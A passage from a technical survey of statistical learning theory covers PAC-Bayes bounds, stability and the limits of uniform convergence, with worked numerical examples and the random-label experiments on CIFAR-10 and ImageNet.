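If P depends on the sample, the proof fails at the step that swaps the order of the averages. For example, if P and Q both put all their probability on the memorising function from the first section, the divergence is 0. With 10,000 examples, the formula would then allow a gap of only 0.02, but the true gap is 1. P may still depend on the distribution D, because D is not random.

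The guarantee applies to a Gibbs classifier, which draws a new model from Q for each input. A continuous prior over real-valued weights gives probability 0 to any single weight vector. If Q put all its probability on the trained weights, its divergence from the prior would be infinite, so Q has to spread out around them.

### Training on the bound itself

Because the theorem holds for every posterior at once, an algorithm can search for the posterior with the smallest bound. This is easiest with a version by Catoni, which Leroux and colleagues derive by using t · (R(f) − R_S(f)) as φ in the change of measure. For any t > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

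R(Q) ≤ R_S(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / t + t/(8n)

Minimising the right-hand side means minimising the average training error plus KL(Q‖P)/t. The minimiser is the Gibbs posterior, which reweights the prior in proportion to exp(−t · R_S(f)). Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that this algorithm, with penalty strength 1/t, is uniformly stable with β ≤ t/n. A small t therefore makes the algorithm stable but keeps Q close to the prior.

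In the example with 5,000 nats, the best t is about 45,000 and the bound again allows a gap of 0.22. At this t, the stability result gives only β ≤ 0.89, which is useless. Uniform stability must hold even for the worst dataset, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound depends on the divergence that training produced on the dataset used.

The exact Gibbs posterior is intractable for a neural network, so researchers usually restrict Q to Gaussian distributions over the weights and minimise the bound by gradient descent, with a smooth loss in place of the error rate.

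### Noise around a flat solution

Let the prior be a Gaussian centred at the random initial weights w₀, with standard deviation ν for every weight, and let the posterior have the same spread around the trained weights w. Then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2ν²)

If training moves the weights a distance of 10 and ν = 0.1, the divergence is 5,000 nats. Doubling ν reduces it to 1,250 and the allowance from 0.22 to 0.11, but more noise tends to raise the training error of the randomised network. A large ν works only if the loss stays low throughout a wide region around w, which is what researchers mean by a flat solution. This condition is hard to meet because, in a network with a million weights, noise of 0.1 per weight adds a vector of length about 100, ten times the distance the weights moved in training.

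Weights also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Banerjee, Chen and Zhou (2020), in *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds*, give each weight a noise variance of 1/h, where h is the second derivative of the training loss with respect to that weight, and cap this variance at ν². The divergence is then at most the distance term above plus half the sum of ln(ν²h) over the weights with h > 1/ν². In their experiments, few weights had h above this threshold. If the prior has a separate variance for each weight, sharp curvature adds little to the bound for a weight that training barely moves, but much more for one that moves far.

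### What rescaling does to flatness

The flatness of a ReLU network depends on how its weights are scaled. Multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by a factor c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. However, this divides the second derivatives with respect to the incoming weights by c² and multiplies those with respect to the outgoing weights by c². A flatness measure based on these derivatives can therefore rank two identical predictors differently.

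*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) shows that the KL divergence has the same defect, using a network with a single hidden neuron, w₂ · max(w₁x, 0). The prior is a Gaussian around zero, and the posterior gives each weight noise in proportion to its size. With both weights and the prior's standard deviation equal to 1, the divergence is 1 nat. Rescaling the posterior with c = 10 raises the divergence to 99 nats, and c = 100 raises it to about 10,000, even though the random predictor stays the same.

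Banerjee and colleagues describe their bound as scale-invariant because rescaling does not change a KL divergence. That holds only if we rescale the prior along with the posterior, but in a PAC-Bayes bound the prior is chosen before training and stays fixed. Yang and colleagues define flatness through the losses of the models in Q, according to whether these models make the same errors on the training examples. Rescaling does not affect this definition, but their bound still contains the divergence between distributions over models, which does change if we compute it from the weights.

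Rouchouse and colleagues remove the problem by mapping the weights to quantities that rescaling cannot change, and then comparing the distributions of those quantities. The quantities are the products of weights along each path through the network, together with the signs of the weights. The PAC-Bayes proof works unchanged for them, and the divergence between their distributions is never larger than the divergence between the original weight distributions. Nobody has a practical way to compute the new divergence, since even a product of two Gaussian weights has no convenient formula. But it is at most the smallest divergence that rescaling the prior and the posterior can give, and Rouchouse and colleagues found an algorithm that converges to that minimum. The rescaling may depend on the data, because it does not change the distributions used in the bound.

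They tested this on fully connected networks for MNIST and a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with 86 per cent test accuracy. Rescaling typically cut the divergence to about a quarter and the bound to about half, as expected from the square root in the theorem. It made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous.

### Priors from part of the data, and short descriptions

A prior centred at random initial weights reflects little knowledge of the task. We can do better by training on part of the sample, centring the prior at the resulting weights, and computing the bound on the remaining examples. The bound is valid because the prior does not depend on those remaining examples. If 25,000 of the 50,000 examples are used for the prior, and the final weights are a distance of 2 from its centre, the divergence at ν = 0.1 falls from 5,000 to 200 nats. Although only 25,000 examples remain for the bound, the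 allowance falls from 0.22 to 0.065.

In the limiting case of this method, Q equals the prior, the divergence is 0 and the remaining examples serve as an ordinary test set, so the bound no longer explains generalisation. Any PAC-Bayes bound that uses data to choose its prior therefore has to be judged against the test-set bound that those examples would provide.

Mhammedi and colleagues use every example for both purposes. They train a prior on each half of the sample and apply it to the other half, so the bound contains the sum of two divergences but has the full n in the denominator. Tighter PAC-Bayes bounds multiply the divergence by the training error. Mhammedi and colleagues replace that error with the average squared difference between the losses of the posterior's models and those of a model trained on the half that excludes the example. This difference is small if the algorithm is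 stable on the actual data, even when many training labels are wrong.

For logistic regression on a dataset of 6,500 mushrooms, where the test error was 0.002, their bound was 0.018 and Maurer's was 0.055. On 244 examples of another dataset, their bound was looser, at 0.52 compared with Maurer's 0.41. Part of the gain comes from the trained priors, which also tighten Maurer's bound substantially when the algorithm is stable.

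Compression uses a different kind of prior knowledge. Before seeing the data, we fix a code for networks in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and give a network with a description of b bits a prior probability of 2⁻ᵇ. If the posterior puts all its probability on that network, the divergence is b · ln 2, so 5,000 nats corresponds to about 900 bytes. A network that compresses to 100 kilobytes has a divergence of about 550,000 nats, and reducing its allowance to 0.1 requires about 28 million examples. As Mhammedi and colleagues note, PAC-Bayes bounds for networks have nonetheless been non-trivial on MNIST and on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs.

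### From a random predictor to the trained one

People deploy one network and do not add fresh noise for every input, so a guarantee for the randomised predictor covers a slightly different predictor from the one they use. A compression bound avoids this problem, but it covers the compressed network, not the original.

The error rate of a majority vote over the models in Q is at most twice that of the Gibbs classifier, because whenever the vote is wrong, at least half the probability in Q lies on models that are wrong. A bound of 0.1 on the Gibbs classifier's error rate therefore gives a bound of 0.2 for the vote.

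Leroux and colleagues present a bound for a single network drawn from Q. It replaces the divergence, which is the average of log(Q(f)/P(f)) over Q, with the value of log(Q(f)/P(f)) at the drawn network. For the two Gaussians above, this logarithm has mean 5,000 and standard deviation 100, so a draw two standard deviations above the mean raises the allowance only from 0.224 to 0.228. The guarantee covers the network with noise added once, which can be deployed, but it still does not cover the trained weights at the centre of Q.

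Margins can extend the bound from the noisy networks to the trained network at their centre. If noise rarely changes the scores by more than half the required margin ρ, then the noisy networks usually have a small margin where the trained network makes an error, and where they have a small margin on the sample, the trained network usually does too. This argument is old for linear predictors. For deep networks, it generally requires a limit on how much noise in the weights can change the output, and the usual limit contains the product of the layers' norms, the same factor that made the Rademacher bounds so large.

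Banerjee and colleagues avoid that product by using the fact that, for any one input, a ReLU network acts as a linear network made up of its active connections. Their bound applies to the trained network itself. It adds a term that shrinks exponentially as the margin grows and requires an extra margin that depends on the norm of the weights. They did not try to make the bound numerically tight.

### Stability as a source of priors

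A prior may depend on D, so it can have the same unknown centre as the ball of Liu and colleagues, the average of the trained weight vector over all training sets. Rivasplata, Parrado-Hernández and colleagues, in *PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms with instance-dependent priors* (2018), centre a Gaussian prior there and the posterior at the vector A(S) that training returned. The divergence is then

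‖A(S) − E[A(S)]‖² / (2ν²)

and stability limits the numerator, as it limited the radius of that ball. A version of McDiarmid's inequality for vectors gives a slightly smaller limit than before. If replacing one example moves the trained vector by at most α, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖A(S) − E[A(S)]‖ ≤ α√n · ( 1 + √( ln(1/δ) / 2 ) )

The support vector machine with 10,000 examples, κ = 1 and λ = 0.01 has α = 0.01, and the distance is at most 2.4 with probability 0.975. Noise of ν = 0.1 changes scores by about 0.1, which is small compared with the required margin of 1. The divergence is then at most 278 nats, and the bound adds 0.12 to the average training error, at 95 per cent confidence overall. If the prior were at the origin and the weight vector had its maximum length of 10, the divergence would be 5,000 nats and the bound would add 0.50.

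In experiments on small datasets, Rivasplata and colleagues found that the earlier stability bounds of Bousquet and Elisseeff and of Liu and colleagues were trivial for almost all settings of the penalty and kernel width. Their own bound gave non-trivial values, and they believe it was the first bound from uniform stability of the weights to do so. It was tighter than the bound with the prior at the origin on the smallest dataset when the penalty was strong, but became loose when the penalty was weak. They left neural networks to future work, since applying their theorem there would need a value of α for stochastic gradient descent.

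London, in *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Randomized Learning with Application to Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), had removed the need for a prior over weights altogether. SGD picks a random training example at each of T steps, and London places both distributions on this sequence of picks. The natural prior is uniform sampling. If training also samples uniformly, the divergence is 0 however far the weights travel, and stability accounts for the model's dependence on the data. A positive divergence arises only when training favours some examples, for instance hard ones, in response to the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every sampling distribution Q, the average gap is at most

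γ + √( 2 · (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2/δ)) · ( (L + 2nγ)²/n + 4Tη² ) )

where η is the largest change in loss when one pick in the sequence changes. London proved that both γ and η are small for strongly convex objectives, of order 1/n and 1/T. For other objectives London offers a weaker theorem that does not need η but contains 1/δ without a logarithm.

The factor (L + 2nγ)²/n is the one from the 2002 stability theorem, and it makes the bound vacuous when γ is of order 1/√n. Zhou, Lei and Kabán, in *Toward Better PAC-Bayes Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2023), replaced it with the later analysis of weakly interacting functions. They obtain a gap of order

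(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) · max{ γ̄ · (ln n)², L/√n }

where γ̄ is the average of γ over sequences drawn from the prior. The result needs neither η nor strong convexity, only that γ rarely lies far above its average, which they verify for SGD on convex losses, including non-smooth ones. It improves on London's rate by up to a factor of √n. But the divergence now stands outside the square root. If γ is already of order 1/n, London's bound has the better dependence on Q, by a factor of about the square root of the divergence plus ln(1/δ). Both results need a stability constant for the algorithm, so for neural networks they exchange the question of where the prior comes from for the question of whether training is stable.

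### Thresholds on a line

PAC-Bayes bounds fail on some very easy learning problems. A threshold classifier labels every whole number up to some k as −1 and every larger number as +1. If the true labels follow such a rule, any algorithm that returns a threshold consistent with the sample has an error rate below 1/4, with 99 per cent confidence, after fewer than 50 examples, whatever the distribution of inputs. *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) proves that no PAC-Bayes bound can establish this. For every algorithm, sample size and number K, there is a distribution, with labels given by a threshold, such that under any prior, with probability at least 1/16, either the posterior's divergence from the prior exceeds K or its population risk exceeds 1/4. This holds even if the prior is chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

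Catoni's monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) treats thresholds between 0 and 1 with a uniform prior. Let the posterior be uniform over the thresholds that fit the sample, which are those between the last −1 and the first +1. Its divergence from the prior is then the logarithm of 1 over the width of that gap. With 10,000 evenly spread inputs, this is about 9 nats. If D puts all the inputs in an interval of width 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the divergence is above 2,300 nats. A prior that depends on D could solve this problem by concentrating on that interval, but Livni and Moran show that every algorithm has some distribution for which no such solution exists.

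Their proof uses Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that every sufficiently large structure must contain. For any algorithm, a large enough set of numbers contains a large subset on which the output depends almost entirely on the order and labels of the examples rather than their values. The hard distribution is uniform over this subset, with the true threshold in the middle. An accurate posterior's probability of predicting +1 must rise from near 0 on the left to near 1 on the right. This probability can change substantially only at the n training examples, so it must jump by about 1/n or more at one of them. If we move that example without changing the order, the jump moves with it. The jump can therefore occur in very many places, and no single prior can give enough probability to posteriors for all of them. The divergence is at least of order 1/n² times the logarithm of the number of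 places, up to smaller factors.

The result depends on an unbounded set of inputs. For 64-bit numbers, a uniform prior over all thresholds gives a divergence of at most 44 nats, and with 10,000 examples and no training errors, Maurer's form then bounds the error rate by 0.0053. Livni and Moran's lower limit on the sample size grows only with the number of times one must take the logarithm of the domain size to reach 1 or less, which is 5 for 64-bit numbers. They call this weak dependence perhaps the biggest caveat of their result. The limitation also disappears if the distribution of inputs is known, because a short list of thresholds then approximates all the others.

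Still, this limitation does separate PAC-Bayes from the other two approaches. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, so uniform convergence covers them on any domain. Livni and Moran point out that the one-nearest-neighbour rule also learns them, and this rule has hypothesis stability of at most 1/n for every distribution, so the leave-one-out guarantee of Rogers and Wagner applies. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) extends the limitation beyond thresholds. If some algorithm learns a class with a suitably bounded divergence from a prior that may depend on D, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on a learner that predicts labels one at a time, given that some model in the class is always right.

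One answer is to let the prior depend on the data but not on which examples trained the model. Suppose we draw 2n examples and choose the training half by coin flips. Thresholds can label the 2n inputs in at most 2n + 1 ways, so for every data distribution, a uniform prior over these labellings gives a divergence of at most ln(2n + 1), or about 10 nats for n = 10,000. *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (2021) develops this idea, called conditional mutual information, and shows that it can also express leave-one-out arguments.

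Ordinary priors also have this problem outside artificial domains. The average divergence is smallest when the prior is the average of the posteriors over all training sets, and it then equals the mutual information between the sample and the trained model. *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (2023) shows that, in general convex learning, any algorithm that reaches a low population risk must, on some distributions, have mutual information that grows with the number of dimensions. Yet penalised training-error minimisation solves the same problems with a number of examples that does not depend on the dimension, and its uniform stability is enough to prove this.

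## Whether a guarantee can ignore the learning algorithm

A Rademacher bound depends on the class of models and holds for any model an algorithm picks from it. Ignoring the algorithm loses little if uniform convergence holds whenever learning is possible. A problem is learnable if some algorithm's expected population risk approaches the lowest in the class as n grows, at a rate that holds for every distribution D. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) reviews the classical result that, for binary classification, learnability, uniform convergence and finite VC dimension are equivalent.

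An infinite VC dimension prevents learning because, for any n, there are 2n inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose coin flips decide their labels. A sample of n examples leaves at least half of these inputs unseen, and any algorithm gets half of the unseen labels wrong on average. Its expected error is therefore at least 1/4, although some model in the class makes no errors. The same argument applies to nearest neighbours, whose class has infinite VC dimension. The leave-one-out guarantee for that rule concerns how well we can estimate its risk, which may still be high.

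So in classification, whenever a problem is learnable, minimising training error is enough. A similar equivalence holds for regression.

### Finding a centre when coordinates are missing

Vapnik's general learning setting allows any loss ℓ(w, z) of a model w on an example z, so it also includes clustering, density estimation and convex optimisation. Vapnik knew that learning is trivially possible here without uniform convergence. If we add to any class one model with a lower loss than all the others on every example, minimising training error will always find it, however complex the rest of the class is.

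Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found an example that is not trivial in this sense. Each example consists of a point x in the unit ball and a mask a, a list of zeros and ones that marks which coordinates of x someone recorded. A model is also a point w in the unit ball, and its loss is its distance from x over the recorded coordinates:

ℓ(w, (x, a)) = √( a₁(w₁ − x₁)² + a₂(w₂ − x₂)² + … )

This loss is convex in w and has Lipschitz constant 1. Suppose that x is always 0 and that each mask entry is a fair coin flip. The best model is then w = 0, with a population risk of 0. Any given coordinate is unrecorded in all n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If there are 2ⁿ coordinates, at least one is unrecorded throughout with probability above 0.63, and if there are infinitely many, this is certain. The unit vector along such a coordinate has a training error of 0. In a fresh example, that coordinate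 is recorded with probability 1/2, and the loss is then 1, so the population risk is 1/2.

This vector minimises training error, and because there are infinitely many coordinates, no amount of data rules out every such vector. An algorithm could still by luck return w = 0, which also has zero training error. To prevent this, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a small term to the loss that pulls every coordinate towards 1. The training-error minimiser is then unique and lies on the surface of the ball. Its risk is at least 1/2, compared with 0.01 for w = 0.

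The Rademacher bound for linear functions also holds in any number of dimensions, but in that setting the loss depends on w only through the number w · x. The loss here depends on the length of a random part of w, so the contraction lemma does not apply.

### How the penalty restores learning

If the algorithm minimises the training error plus (λ/2)‖w‖², this penalty makes it uniformly stable, as with kernel methods. The stability constant is γ = 4G²/(λn), where G is the Lipschitz constant of the loss.

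The expected generalisation gap is at most γ, and the solution's training error can exceed that of the best model w* by up to (λ/2)‖w*‖². If no model has norm above B, the expected excess risk is therefore at most

λB²/2 + 4G²/(λn)

With G = B = 1 and n = 10,000, the best λ is about 0.028, and the excess risk is at most 0.028 on average, even in infinitely many dimensions.

Uniform convergence fails here in a ball of any radius r, because the vector of length r along an unrecorded coordinate has zero training error and a risk of r/2. The penalty's success therefore cannot be explained, as it often is, by saying that the penalty confines the solution to a small ball where uniform convergence holds. Nor can a limit on the norm replace the penalty, because the right limit depends on D. If x is always 0, r must shrink to 0, but if x is always the same unit vector, r must approach 1. The penalty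 strength λ can be set without knowing which case applies.

Vapnik tried to exclude trivial problems by requiring strict consistency. Under this condition, if we discard every model with risk below some threshold, the lowest training error among the remaining models must still converge to their lowest risk. For training-error minimisation, strict consistency is equivalent to one-sided uniform convergence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that strict consistency is too strong a requirement, because the penalised problem violates it even though no single model dominates the others. They leave open whether any well-known application of machine learning is learnable without uniform convergence.

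### Stability as the condition for learnability

Their main theorem replaces uniform convergence with stability. A problem is learnable if and only if there is an algorithm with two properties:

- For every sample and every test point, replacing one training example changes the loss by an amount that, averaged over the n possible positions, goes to zero as n grows.
- For every distribution, its training error exceeds the lowest in the class by an amount that goes to zero on average.

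One direction has a short proof. By the renaming identity, stability implies that the expected population risk is close to the expected training error. The second property implies that this training error is close to the minimum training error, which on average is no higher than the risk of the best model.

For the other direction, any algorithm that learns the problem can be run on only √n of the n examples. It still learns, though more slowly. Replacing an example matters only if it is among those √n, so the average effect over positions is at most 1/√n for a loss between 0 and 1. Nearly all the examples are not used in training and act as a test set, so the training error is close to the population risk.

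The remaining step is to show that this training error is nearly the lowest possible. An algorithm that learns under every distribution also learns when the distribution is the training set S itself, so given a few random draws from S, it returns a model that nearly minimises the training error on S. Those draws are also a sample from D, so the same model nearly minimises the population risk. The lowest training error and the lowest population risk must therefore be close.

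The theorem describes what is possible in the limit, and its rates are poor. If the original algorithm has an excess risk of 1/√n, the proof bounds the new algorithm's excess training error by 3/n^(1/8) + 8/√n, which is above 1 for 10,000 examples.

If the algorithm may be randomised, the theorem holds with uniform stability in place of the averaged condition. The construction trains on a random subset of √n examples, so each example has only a small chance of affecting the output. Randomisation also avoids the problem that a deterministic classifier cannot be uniformly stable under the 0-1 loss unless it ignores its data.

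The theorem guarantees that some stable algorithm exists, but other successful algorithms may be unstable. For example, each model could be a finite set of numbers between 0 and 1, with a loss of 1 on examples in the set and 0 on all others. One algorithm for this problem returns the sample, or the empty set if the sample contains a repeated number. Under a continuous distribution, its training error is 1 and its population risk is 0. It learns this problem under every distribution, though it is neither stable nor close to minimising training error.

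Mukherjee and colleagues had already shown in 2006 that training-error minimisation in classification and regression is consistent exactly when it is leave-one-out stable, but their proof that stability is necessary relied on uniform convergence. *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*, by Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, proved the equivalence without uniform convergence, so the result also covers problems like the penalised one above. The stability condition is that β₂, the average change in loss on the removed example, goes to zero for every distribution.

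When an algorithm minimises training error, removing an example can never lower the loss on it, because the model trained without it would then have a lower total loss on the full sample than the minimiser. None of these changes in loss is negative, so large ones cannot cancel in the average. The unpenalised problem with missing coordinates fails this test of stability. A coordinate that is unrecorded in the other n − 1 examples has an even chance of being recorded in the one left out, so leaving an example out raises the loss on it from 0 to 1 half the time.

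### A classifier that memorises harmless noise

The results so far concern learning under every distribution. With neural networks, we ask the narrower question of why one algorithm does well on one kind of data. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability and still fail to explain why that algorithm does well.

The natural repair is to drop the models that training never returns. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) did this as fully as possible, keeping only the models that an algorithm returns on typical samples from D, and constructed problems in which uniform convergence fails even for this set.

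In their linear example, each input has two parts. The first has a few dimensions and equals 2yu, where y = ±1 is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second is Gaussian noise in m dimensions, where m is very large and each dimension has variance 32/m, so the noise vector's squared length is close to 32. The weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step of size 1 on each of the n training examples to increase y times the score. The weights on the first part end at 2nu, and the weights on the second end at the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

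On a fresh example, the signal adds 4 to the margin. The noise adds a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/m), because independent noise vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With n = 10,000 and m = 10 million, this standard deviation is about 1, and the error rate is about 0.00004. For a training example, the weights contain a copy of its noise vector, which adds 32 to the margin and brings it to about 36.

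Let S′ be the training set with the sign of every noise vector reversed and the labels unchanged. The model trained on S has margins of about 4 − 32 = −28 on S′, so it misclassifies every example. But S′ is as probable a sample as S, because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

A uniform bound may exclude a fraction δ of samples, but it must exclude the same samples for all models. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, neither S nor S′ is excluded, so the bound must hold for the model trained on S when we evaluate it on S′. That model has error 1 on S′ and a population risk ε close to 0, so any two-sided bound, meaning one on the absolute value of the gap, is at least 1 − ε. Discarding more models cannot lower the bound, since every model in the set is one that training returns on a typical sample.

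The standard Rademacher bound also fails on the same example, in a more familiar way. The trained weight vector has length about 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the training margins are about 36. The complexity term 2Bκ/(ρ√n) is therefore about 1.9 for every n, because the √n in the weight vector's length cancels the √n in the denominator.

### Weight norms that grow with the data

Nagarajan and Kolter saw similar growth in real networks. They used SGD with batch size 1 to train five-layer networks on different numbers n of MNIST images, until 99 per cent of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as n^(−0.43). The distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew in proportion to n.

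The spectral-norm bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a related bound by Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as n^0.68, where n is the number of training examples. Doubling the data cut the test error by about a quarter but raised the bounds by about 60 per cent. The bounds therefore got the direction of the effect wrong, which is a worse fault than being too large. They behaved better with larger batches, so their growth depends partly on how the network is trained.

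The distance between the weights learned from two independent training sets also grew with n, so measuring distance from the average trained network instead of the starting point would not remove the growth.

In another experiment, Nagarajan and Kolter looked for an equivalent of S′ for a network. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and flipped its label, which gives a sample with the same distribution as the original. The trained network misclassified every point in these samples, which had up to 60,000 points, while its test error kept falling with n. They conjecture that SGD generally finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny, data-dependent distortions near the training points. The evidence comes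 from an artificial task, and they note that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

### Comparing with a simpler predictor

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the counterexample and apply uniform convergence to a different predictor. For any surrogate Q, which may be random and may depend on the data, the expected gap of the trained model f is the sum of the expectations of three differences:

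[R(f) − R(Q)] + [R(Q) − R_S(Q)] + [R_S(Q) − R_S(f)]

Only the middle difference is a generalisation gap, and uniform convergence has to hold only for the surrogates. The first and last differences measure how closely the surrogate matches the trained model, and they need a separate argument.

The illustration uses inputs of 2d bits. The algorithm classifies every input correctly except the exact opposites of its training inputs, with every bit flipped. It therefore has almost no population risk but fails completely on the opposite sample, just like the linear classifier. The surrogate redraws the first k bits of every training input at random. Its errors then rarely fall on the exact opposites of the original inputs, so its error on the opposite sample falls to about 2⁻ᵏ. For 10,000 examples of 100 bits each, redrawing 30 bits is enough to lower the bound on the expected gap to about 0.00013.

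The method's weakness is that the choice of surrogate determines how much uniform convergence explains. A surrogate Q that discards all information about the training data has zero gap on average, which makes the decomposition a tautology, while one that discards none leaves the original problem unsolved. In the bit example, the structure of the task shows which information to discard, but there is no such guide for a network trained on photographs.

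### Counting only models that fit the data

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) point out in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* that the failure in the counterexample is harmless. The model trained on S has a low population risk but a high error on S′, so the error on S′ overestimates the risk, and a guarantee only has to exclude underestimates. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this limitation, but reply that existing proofs bound both overestimates and underestimates. In the Rademacher proof, for instance, the random signs make the two interchangeable.

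Every model in the pruned set has low risk, so a one-sided bound for the set is trivially true, but this assumes what we want to prove. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for a condition that we can check on the training data, and restricted uniform convergence to models with zero training error. We then never have to compare the model trained on S with S′, because it does not fit S′.

The test case is linear regression with a few useful features and a huge number of junk features, each with a tiny variance. The labels contain noise of variance σ², so σ² is the lowest possible risk under the squared loss. The smallest-norm solution that fits all the noisy labels still approaches this risk as the number of training examples n grows, provided that the total variance of the junk features grows more slowly than n. The junk features let the solution fit the label noise in the training set, but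 their contributions to the prediction almost cancel on a new input.

Two-sided uniform convergence over all models of that norm fails, with a gap that grows without limit. Restricting the set to typical outputs still leaves a gap of at least 3σ², by the same sign-reversal argument. But among models that fit the training data exactly and have at most c times the smallest possible norm, the worst risk approaches c²σ². A norm 10 per cent above the minimum therefore raises the worst risk by at most 21 per cent. Neither low norm nor a perfect fit is enough on its own to guarantee this.

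Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the result to linear regression with Gaussian inputs of any covariance. With high probability, every weight vector of norm at most B that fits the data exactly has a risk of at most

(1 + o(1)) · B² · E‖x‖² / n

where o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. The leading constant of 1 is essential, because a bound of 2σ² could not show that the risk approaches σ². An earlier bound of the same shape held for much more general data, but with a constant of 200,000 and a factor of (ln n)³.

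The proof depends on Gaussian inputs, though Koehler and colleagues see no reason why the result should not hold more widely. It also does not settle the original counterexample, in which the weight vector that keeps the memorised noise and drops the signal has a smaller norm than the trained vector and margins of about 32 on the training set, yet does no better than chance on fresh examples. A limit on the norm and a perfect fit are therefore not enough to guarantee generalisation in that problem, so a proof along these lines would need a narrower class.

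The replies thus show that uniform convergence can explain a perfect fit to noisy data in some cases, but those cases are linear regression and artificial tasks. In 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues still considered it unclear whether such explanations apply to practical neural networks.

### PAC-Bayes and stability on the same example

Nagarajan and Kolter state that PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous in their examples. For Maurer's form of the theorem, we can see why. Let Q be a posterior, chosen from S, whose models behave like the trained classifier, with an error of 0 on S, 1 on S′ and ε on fresh data. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the theorem holds on both samples, and it holds for every posterior at once. Applied to Q on the sample S′, it gives

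ln(1/ε) = kl(1 ‖ ε) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

The right-hand side is the same for S. Q makes no errors on S, so a right-hand side this large gives a risk bound of at least 1 − ε. No prior avoids this problem, even one chosen with full knowledge of D. A posterior that suppresses the noise weights would avoid it, but it would describe a different classifier, and we would again need an argument connecting that classifier to the original.

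Whether the counterexample applies to stability depends on the kind of stability. Nagarajan and Kolter only mention stability as a promising direction, but their construction is simple enough to check this. The table gives the approximate margins when an example is in the training set and when it is left out.

| Test point | Margin with the example | Margin without it |
|---|---|---|
| The example itself | 36 | 4 |
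| The example with its noise reversed | −28 | 4 |
| An unrelated fresh example | 4 | 4 |

Uniform stability fails because of the second row. Leaving out one example changes the prediction on that example's reversed copy from wrong to right, so β = 1, even for the margin loss when the required margin is small. Raising the required margin does not help, because a single example changes some scores by 32 and the training margins are only 36. The refined bounds of Liu and colleagues and of Rivasplata and colleagues also fail, because replacing one example moves the weight vector by about 8 however large n is.

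The averaged notions of stability still hold, because a fresh example is almost never close to a reversed training example. Leaving out an example lowers its margin from 36 to 4, but the prediction remains correct except with probability 0.00004. With 10,000 examples, β₁ + β₂ is at most about 0.00012, and the guarantee from Chebyshev's inequality bounds the gap by 0.09 at 95 per cent confidence. These coefficients come from knowing D, including that errors on fresh examples are rare. Someone with only the training set could compute the leave-one-out error, which would be close to zero, but would still need a separate argument that β₁ is small.

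## What fitting random labels shows about each approach

The classifier in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example memorises noise in its inputs, and ordinary image classifiers can memorise noise in their labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave every training image a randomly chosen class label and trained standard networks on the result. These labels are unrelated to the images, so no model can beat guessing on new examples.

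### The experiment

The experiment used CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images in 10 classes, and ImageNet, with 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were small versions of the image classifiers Inception and AlexNet and two fully connected networks, each with between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct labels after training without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (switching off random neurons during training) or data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images).

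| Network and dataset | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100 / 85.8 | 100 / 9.8 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100 / 76.1 | 99.8 / 9.9 |
| Three hidden layers of 512, CIFAR-10 | 100 / 52.4 | 100 / 10.5 |
| One hidden layer of 512, CIFAR-10 | 100 / 50.5 | 99.3 / 10.6 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.5 / 59.8 | 95.2 / 0.1 |

The training settings were the same for true and random labels, and random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of Gaussian noise. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily to 90 per cent as the share of random labels increased.

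Regularisation had little effect in most of these experiments. With weight decay and dropout, Inception V3 still fitted 91 per cent of the random ImageNet labels. On CIFAR-10, weight decay stopped only AlexNet from fitting random labels. With the true labels, turning off weight decay and data augmentation lowered the small Inception's test accuracy only from 89 to 86 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + m weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of m numbers each. They project the inputs onto a line where no two coincide and give each input a hidden neuron that switches on just before that input's position. The first input activates one neuron, the second activates two, and so on, so we can set the output weights one after another to produce any labels. About 102,000 weights are enough to fit any labels on the experiment's 50,000 CIFAR-10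 images, which were cropped to 2,352 numbers each.

### Rademacher complexity

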